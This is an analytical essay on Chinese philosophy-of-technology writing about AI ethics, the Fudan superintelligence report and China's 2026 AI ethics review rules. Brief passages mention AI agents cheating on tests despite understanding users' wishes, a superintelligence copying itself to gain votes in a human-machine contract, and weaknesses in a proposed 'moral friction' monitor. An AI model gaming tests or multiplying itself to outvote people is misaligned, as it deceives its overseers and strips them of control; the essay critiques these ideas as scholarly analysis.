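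AI agents in late 2026 are a serious problem for this argument. They have no fragile bodies to maintain, yet they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, from instructions that leave much unsaid. To do this they must keep picking out the few facts that matter, which Dennett's robots could not do. Xia submitted his paper in March 2024, when this was much less clear. His nursing example holds up better, since nurses learn partly by touch.

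Agents still misbehave, but often not because they misunderstand. An agent that cheats on a test may know what its users want, so more common sense would not stop it. Such cheating fits neither of his two problems, since the agent can understand its users and is not a living thing with needs of its own. Building fragile machines seems unwise, because it would create a rival with an interest in survival to solve a problem that other systems are solving without such an interest.

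If people do build such machines, Xia proposes value symbiosis. One of its two principles, *mutual benefit*, is that people and machines each do better when the other does well. Designers could give people and machines different habitats, for example by making machines prefer deserts, and different work, with machines carrying bricks while people write poetry. Each should also supply something the other needs, such as electricity from people and data processing from machines.

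*Mutual recognition* means that each side accepts the other's values and worth. He adds this because people also fight over religion, ideology and respect. He thinks recognition requires a shared world and machines that can empathise.

It is hard to see what would make a stronger machine keep to this, since it could build its own power stations and would then no longer need people. Xia sees the problem and says that designers must not let machines control all production or become more general than humans, but a machine with those limits would hardly be a superintelligence.

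Recognition does not stop the stronger side from harming the weaker either. People share a world with farm animals and can empathise with them, but still eat them. He also says designers cannot simply implant values in these machines or instil them through feedback. Yet his plan still requires alignment, though with fewer values, because designers must give the machines empathy and a liking for deserts.

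Xia thinks alignment and symbiosis suit different technologies, so he does not choose between them. He describes an "innovation-risk spiral" in which each solution creates the next danger. Societies can stop innovating or accept the spiral, and he says only that they must live with their decision.

Luo and Li (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, take a more gradual view. They argue that AI develops from a tool into a collaborator and then into a "quasi-subject" that shares in moral life by shaping how people perceive and act. They work at a journalism school. Their theory comes from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, but their example of an emerging quasi-subject is a traffic-light system in Hangzhou.

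### The Fudan report on superintelligence

A team under Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology, wrote the Fudan report for the World AI Conference in July 2026. They reject three assumptions: that AI develops continuously from narrow to general to super, that its capabilities and risks come in levels, and that it is a tool. They expect superintelligence to be a break with everything before it, but this follows largely from their definition of superintelligence as having first-person experience and self-awareness.

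They then separate empirical risks, such as misinformation and misuse, from ontological risk (存在论风险), in which AI changes the way humans exist. Ontological risk differs from existential risk because AI could transform how people love, think and make decisions while everyone survived, and an AI-designed plague could kill everyone without any such transformation. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, had already distinguished ontological risk, which he called a social science concept, from the "catastrophic risk" that scientists discuss.

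The Fudan team describe ontological risk as "spherical", borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. He held that people always live inside shared spaces: intimate "bubbles" such as a couple, large "globes" such as a nation, and the "foam" of modern society, where people are connected but separate. The team argue that AI creates new spaces of this kind and changes the people inside them.

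Their main case is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google. The team describe the relationship as a deformed bubble, in which the chatbot took a partner's place but could not take on the responsibilities. This description is fair, but Gemini is not a superintelligence, and ordinary methods still apply. Companies can test how a chatbot answers a vulnerable user, researchers can count such cases, and courts can assign liability.

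### A contract with machines

The Fudan team want people and superintelligent machines to agree on a contract that both can revise. They first set out a system in which humans keep the final say. In this system, a neural network monitors an AI system's interactions and measures "moral friction" as *F* = Σ(*L* − *L*₀), where *L* is how badly the working model predicts each piece of text and *L*₀ is how badly an ideal reference model does.

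If *F* passes a threshold, a logic module takes over and looks for contradictory rules, such as a duty to break down a door to save someone and a ban on damaging property. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the module uses a four-valued logic that can mark a statement as both true and false. The AI then stops and explains the conflict in plain language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. Their ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

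Stopping to ask is sensible, but the formula measures how poorly a model predicts text, not how hard a moral choice is. A page in a rare dialect could set off the alarm, while a manipulative love letter might not, because such letters are easy to predict. The total can also keep growing with the length of the text, so a long, harmless conversation could exceed any fixed threshold.

The later part of the Fudan report instead proposes that a person who rejects all AI enhancement and a superintelligence each have one equal vote whenever the parties revise the contract. The team argue that an unequal contract would amount to a command, which a machine much stronger than humans would have no reason to obey. But such a machine would have no obvious reason to obey an equal contract either. The team themselves point out that states abandon agreements once they grow strong enough. They also list self-copying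 among the risks of AI agents, and a machine that can copy itself might produce as many voters as it needs.

An "ethicist AI" would look after this contract in three ways:

- **Mapping moral opinion.** It would look for the shape of people's judgements. Views on theft might form one cluster and views on abortion two, in which case the contract should leave room for both.
- **Settling conflicts.** It would look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing course alone. If one AI wants to treat young patients first and another insists that all lives are equal, the result might be to put the young first 80 per cent of the time.
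- **Calling for revision.** It would test the contract against extreme scenarios, such as contact with aliens, and summon all parties to renegotiate if the contract failed.

The 80 per cent is only an illustration, because an equilibrium depends on how much each side values each outcome, which the team never specify. An equilibrium can also be unfair. If one party is much stronger, the stable outcome may be the one it prefers.

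### Ethics as an aid to innovation

The Fudan team also sort ethical issues by how they affect innovation, with the stated aim of helping China become a scientific and technological power.

| Effect on innovation | Criteria | Response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinders it | Damages or reorganises the basic order of society; has no technical solution | Caution | Justice, technological divides |
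| Compatible with it | Does not affect the basic order; has a technical solution | Engineering | Privacy, value alignment |
| Promotes it | Strengthens the basic order; improves governance | Law and encouragement | "Technology for good" |

This puts justice among the obstacles and conflicts with an earlier passage in the same chapter, which lists balanced data and fairness measures among existing remedies for discrimination. Value alignment appears as a routine engineering problem, although the team propose a contract because they think one-sided alignment will not be enough for superintelligence. The table suits an official who wants to know which issues will slow development, but it does not help anyone decide which issues matter most.

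Only part of this work comes from the discipline. Seven scholars and five students wrote the Fudan report. Among the scholars, Yang lists the philosophy of technology as a field and Xu Zhihong lists Marxism and science and technology. The others work on subjects such as logic, medieval philosophy, medical ethics and the public acceptance of robots. The connection to the discipline is clearer among the 11 advisers. Duan Weiwen and Liu Yongmou work in the philosophy of science and technology, and Yan Hongxiu is a vice-president of the Shanghai Society for Dialectics of Nature.

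### How Marxist are these texts?

| Text | Main sources of its argument | Works by Marx or Engels in its references |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan | Marx on practice and machinery | Six volumes |
| Wang and Zhang | Daoist and Confucian thought | None |
| Xia | Dreyfus, enactive cognitive science, theories of recognition | None |
| Luo and Li | Verbeek | None |
| Fudan report | Sloterdijk, Hobbes, the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon | None |

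The papers' arguments support the same conclusion as their reference lists, which are a crude measure because a writer can use Marx's ideas without citing him. Wang and Zhang invoke historical materialism once, for the idea that labour made humans human, and then turn to Cook Ding. Xia takes the struggle for recognition from Axel Honneth of the Frankfurt School, which began among Marxists, but he does not ask who would own the machines that carry the bricks.

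The Fudan team say in their summary that AI will reshape the forces and relations of production, but do not develop the point. They criticise the technology giants, whose algorithms they compare to Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, and propose a contract as the answer. Marx argued in *Capital* that a wage contract between formally equal parties can hide the power that one has over the other. The team do not discuss this objection, which applies even more strongly to a contract with a superintelligence.

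## Does the discipline influence engineers, officials and the public?

Engineers who encounter the dialectics of nature at all probably do so in a one-credit graduate course. Its influence on officials is harder to trace, because China's rules on AI ethics review do not list the people who drafted them. Its influence on the public is the hardest to trace, because people can share a philosopher's opinions without having got them from that philosopher's work.

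### A one-credit course

The course became compulsory in 1987 but is now an elective called "Introduction to Dialectics of Nature". At East China University of Science and Technology, it takes 18 hours and is mainly for master's students in science and engineering. A final essay there counts for 70 per cent of the mark. Fudan University's *Natural Dialectics* (2021) describes a summer version in which four lecturers taught online for two days and students sat a two-hour open-book exam on the third morning. The course was still running in December 2025, when Northeast Forestry University's *2025年秋季学期“自然辩证法概论”课程考试通知* (2025) announced an open-book exam for eight graduate classes and three classes of final-year undergraduates.

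East China's syllabus includes the national outline of 2013, which takes a milder line than Zha Ruqiang did in the 1980s. The outline says the dialectics of nature is only a general guide to research in the particular sciences and does not replace it. But it still calls Marxist philosophy the correct worldview and repeatedly tells students to judge foreign theories by Marxist ones.

The outline covers alienation, Marx's term for what happens when the things people make come to dominate them. Marx observed that machinery in itself shortens working time, while its capitalist use lengthens the working day. The outline therefore attributes alienation to capitalist relations of production, not to the machine. It also includes the Frankfurt School's complaint that modern technology turns people into slaves of consumption, and the ecological Marxists' argument that the pursuit of profit makes technology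 damage the environment. An engineer could use these ideas to ask who gains from an automated system. However, the outline ties alienation so closely to capitalism that it gives a student little help with a system built by a Chinese company.

Ethics fills one of nine subsections in the chapter on science and society. It covers honesty in research, experiments on people and animals, and the duties of engineers, who should put public safety, health and welfare first. Its examples of difficult new technologies are human cloning, gene therapy and enhancement, the internet and nuclear power. AI is not among them, which is understandable for 2013. The chapter on methods also has a short passage that defines technology assessment and classifies it by who does it and when, but does not work through a case.

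Fudan was using a 2018 edition of the outline by the time of its summer course, but the lecturer may matter more than the edition. Zhang Chunmei, who taught the part on science and society, was also deputy head of the ethics department at a human genome research centre in Shanghai, so she could have told students about cases that are not in any national outline. But she had one afternoon to cover everything from alienation to science policy.

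An open-book exam can show that a student has found the right passage, but not whether the course affects engineering. Testing that would require comparing engineers' later conduct, for instance whether those who took the course report more safety faults than similar engineers who did not. Other teaching would complicate the comparison, because engineers who know some AI ethics may well have learned it through a Ministry of Education programme. Wang Shuo describes this programme as making science and technology ethics a general subject, with AI ethics and data ethics as specialised subjects under it.

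### The rules for AI ethics review

On 20 March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*. They set five principles: promote human welfare, respect the right to life, be fair, control risks reasonably, and be open and transparent. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies followed the Opinions with general procedures for ethics review.

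The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued trial measures for AI ethics review on 20 March 2026. The measures keep the five principles and add two, one on protecting privacy and one on keeping AI controllable and trustworthy. They apply to AI research and development that may endanger human dignity, public order, health or the environment, among other things.

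A university, hospital or company that does such work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The project's leader submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a project plan that covers the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users. At least five members meet, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It checks approved projects again, usually at least once a year. For activities on a special government list, a second group of experts reviews the committee's decision, and follow-up checks take place every six months. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

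| Criterion | What the committee looks at |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" |
| Control and reliability | Whether the system copes with extreme conditions and users can intervene |
| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks; ways to make results explainable |
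| Responsibility | Logs that let people trace what happened; staff qualifications |
| Privacy | Protection of data at every stage |

Parts of this resemble the discipline's proposals. Wang and Zhang, the two scholars at Dalian, also want assessment in advance and supervision afterwards. But medical ethics committees have long worked in much the same way, so we cannot tell from the resemblance where the officials got the idea.

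"Algorithmic exploitation", as the government's website gov.cn translates it, is the phrase that sounds most like Marx. The obvious example in China is delivery work, where an app sets the rider's pace. The studies of riders that Wang Shuo cites appeared in a sociology journal in 2020, so the phrase more likely came from sociologists than from philosophers of technology. The measures do not mention alienation or the mode of production, and the six criteria apply in the same way whoever owns the AI system.

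Official policy on human control of AI conflicts with the discipline's boldest ideas. The 2021 national ethics norms for AI require that AI always remain under human control and that people be free to stop using it at any time. The 2026 measures call for checking whether users can control, guide and override a system's basic operations. Xia's value symbiosis and the Fudan team's contract would give machines a status that these rules do not allow.

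### Who wrote the rules?

The measures do not name their drafters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The translation lists the official bodies behind the draft, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. The association also founded an institute for science and technology ethics with Fudan University, so some philosophers had access to people involved in the rules. Showing that anyone used this access would take meeting minutes or a drafter's account.

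In the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025), Zhu Yue, a law scholar at Tongji University, wrote that the draft had reviewers examine five things, namely fairness, control, transparency, responsibility and staff qualifications. The final version makes human welfare and privacy separate criteria and puts qualifications under responsibility. Philosophers may have asked for these changes, but so may privacy lawyers or medical ethicists. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes an expert, Wei Yiming, who praises the measures as an improvement to China's system of ethics institutions. Experts also comment on rules they had no part in writing, so this praise doesn't show that Wei helped write the measures.

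The discipline may have more influence over how the rules work in practice than it had over their wording. Every committee needs someone who knows ethics, and that person can vote to send a project back. A pilot programme that gov.cn reported in May 2026 calls for new committees, regular ethics courses and technical standards based on what reviewers learn. This creates work for philosophers, though an expert in medical ethics could fill the same committee seat. The system also has a gap, because a project can skip the second expert review if it already needs registration or approval that covers ethics, as some generative AI services do.

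### Scholars follow policy

There is better evidence that the state influences the discipline. In November 2022 the editors of *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* explained the origin of a set of papers on ethics governance and education. They wrote that after the Opinions appeared, branches of the national society had quickly organised events with other institutions, which produced an "academic upsurge". The first forum, on ethics education, took place on 31 March, 11 days after the Opinions. The organisers held a second forum in May, and a seminar on designing ethics courses followed in July. In September another branch held a conference on the ethical governance of major technological risks.

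The Opinions clearly affected what the society's branches met to discuss, and when. But this interest existed before the Opinions, as Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu had published on technological risk in 2020.

In the first paper in the set, for example, Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu of Beijing Normal University's School of Marxism blame the worsening alienation of technology on the pursuit of novelty, the profit motive and rivalry between states. They depart from Engels by arguing that abolishing capitalist ownership might have cured the alienation when capital merely used technology, but that the two have now merged and separating them no longer works. They look for a remedy in the Confucian idea of assisting heaven and earth in nourishing all things, and in the Party's slogan of a community with a shared future for mankind.

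This remedy would not help a review committee much. Wang and Gao want firm resistance to high-risk AI and gene editing, but a committee needs to know which projects count as high-risk and what evidence would settle the matter.

Scholars can follow official wording closely. In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for stronger "rule of law, ethics, integrity and safety" in science and technology. Wang Shuo notes that no document at this level had distinguished these four terms or put them in this order before, and he takes this to mean that scholars need a conceptual framework with several levels. Such a framework might be useful, but the order of words in a plan is a poor reason to build one.

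### Is the work any use to regulators?

Wang Shuo himself complains that the field's research does little for governance. He blames its philosophical tradition, in which scholars mostly write about general principles. Organisations around the world published more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, he points out, and the same principles keep returning while concrete measures lag behind. He thinks this could cost the field the trust of officials and the public, and he recommends four kinds of empirical work:

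- **Surveys**, which can follow attitudes across social groups and over time.
- **Case studies**, based on interviews or on watching people at work. Besides the research on delivery riders, he mentions studies of how algorithm engineers see their own responsibility.
- **Analysis of social media.** Officials and experts condemned He Jiankui in 2018, but such analysis found that some members of the public thought it mattered more for China to be first than to follow international ethical standards.
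- **Simulations.** The Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people in many countries whom a self-driving car should save. Newer projects let AI agents play the residents of a town or the doctors and patients in a hospital.

Wang is right that a philosopher who has never watched an engineer at work will struggle to give useful advice. But his methods mostly reveal what people think and do, and a regulator also has to decide what to allow. National pride was popular after the gene-editing scandal, but that did not make the experiment acceptable. Simulated patients may also behave as the language model was trained to behave rather than as real patients do.

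His list also leaves out direct tests of AI systems, such as trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. A review committee would often learn more from such a test than from an opinion poll. The 2026 measures call for better tools to assess and audit risk, and engineers will have to build most of these tools.

### What can surveys show?

The discipline's main journal has already published the kind of survey that Wang wants. *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public* (Zhang, Zhou and Zheng, 2025) reports on 1,052 valid responses to an online questionnaire from 2023. Zhang Xueyi is a philosopher of science at Southeast University, and his co-authors were undergraduates. They started from value-sensitive design, which the American scholar Batya Friedman developed in the 1990s.

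Respondents rated nine values on a scale up to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 3.48 to 3.79. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each rating predicted a person's overall "value sensitivity", which they measured by asking how widespread, important and lasting AI's effects on values are. Transparency was the strongest predictor, followed by fair algorithms, job protection, clear responsibility, human agency, emotional balance and agreement with human values. Information security and the environment had no statistically significant effect, and the team concluded that the public pays them less attention.

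That conclusion does not follow, because if nearly everyone cares about privacy, the privacy rating hardly varies between people and so cannot predict much. The team's own explanation of the age differences also counts against the conclusion. People aged 56 and over scored higher than those aged 18 to 55, which the team attribute partly to older people's strong concern about information security.

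The sample is another weakness. Zhang and colleagues found respondents in several ways, including asking whoever was available and having respondents recruit others. These methods tend to reach people who resemble each other, so the results may not hold for China as a whole. More educated people scored higher, but people who worked in AI scored about the same as everyone else.

Tsinghua University's centre for science, technology and society has run two larger surveys. In 2023, it asked 3,000 members of the public about their trust in scientists and their attitudes to AI, algorithms and facial recognition. In 2024, it asked 5,000 university students what they knew about ethics policy and what they had learned from their ethics courses. Wang Shuo describes the samples and topics of both surveys but does not give the results. The student survey comes closest to measuring the effect of teaching,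 but it concerns ethics education in general, and students cannot always judge how much a course has changed them.

None of these designs can show that the discipline caused anyone's views. Zhang and colleagues compare people by sex, age, education and occupation, but not by whether they have taken the graduate course or read the journals. Even if former students of the course cared more about fairness, they might have chosen it because they already did. To test whether the course changed their views, a researcher would have to question students before and after it and compare them with similar students who did not take it.

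People also get their ideas from other sources. Wang reports that members of the public often cite American blockbusters when they argue about the ethics of technology. *Xinmin Evening News* introduced its page on AI ethics in October 2025 with *The Terminator* and other Hollywood films. On the same page, Dai Yibin, a philosopher at Shanghai University, argued that robots cannot have minds. He relied mainly on a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. Dai also wrote that a robot can never step outside the one purpose its designers gave it, and that a driverless car cannot decide to write an essay. The one-purpose argument was already weak in 2025, when a single model could write essays and computer programs.

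### Computer scientists on AI risk

Some of the most specific Chinese warnings about AI come from computer scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

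Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement that participants signed in London in April 2026. They warned that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They asked governments and developers to make a legal agreement setting the levels of hacking ability at which an AI system would have to be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They also wanted DNA manufacturers to screen orders and developers to remove dangerous material from training data to guard against biological attacks. They mentioned loss of control over autonomous AI as another risk.

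An official could act on most of this, but it is less clear how one could act on a call to assist heaven and earth. The philosophers do read this work. The Fudan team, for example, discuss the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, and say it concentrates on the technology itself. They then set out their own view of how AI changes human existence.

The advice was good, but that does not prove it had any influence either. The London statement came four weeks after the ministries issued their measures, so it cannot have affected them. The group's earlier meetings could have, but the six criteria contain nothing as specific as a limit on hacking ability.
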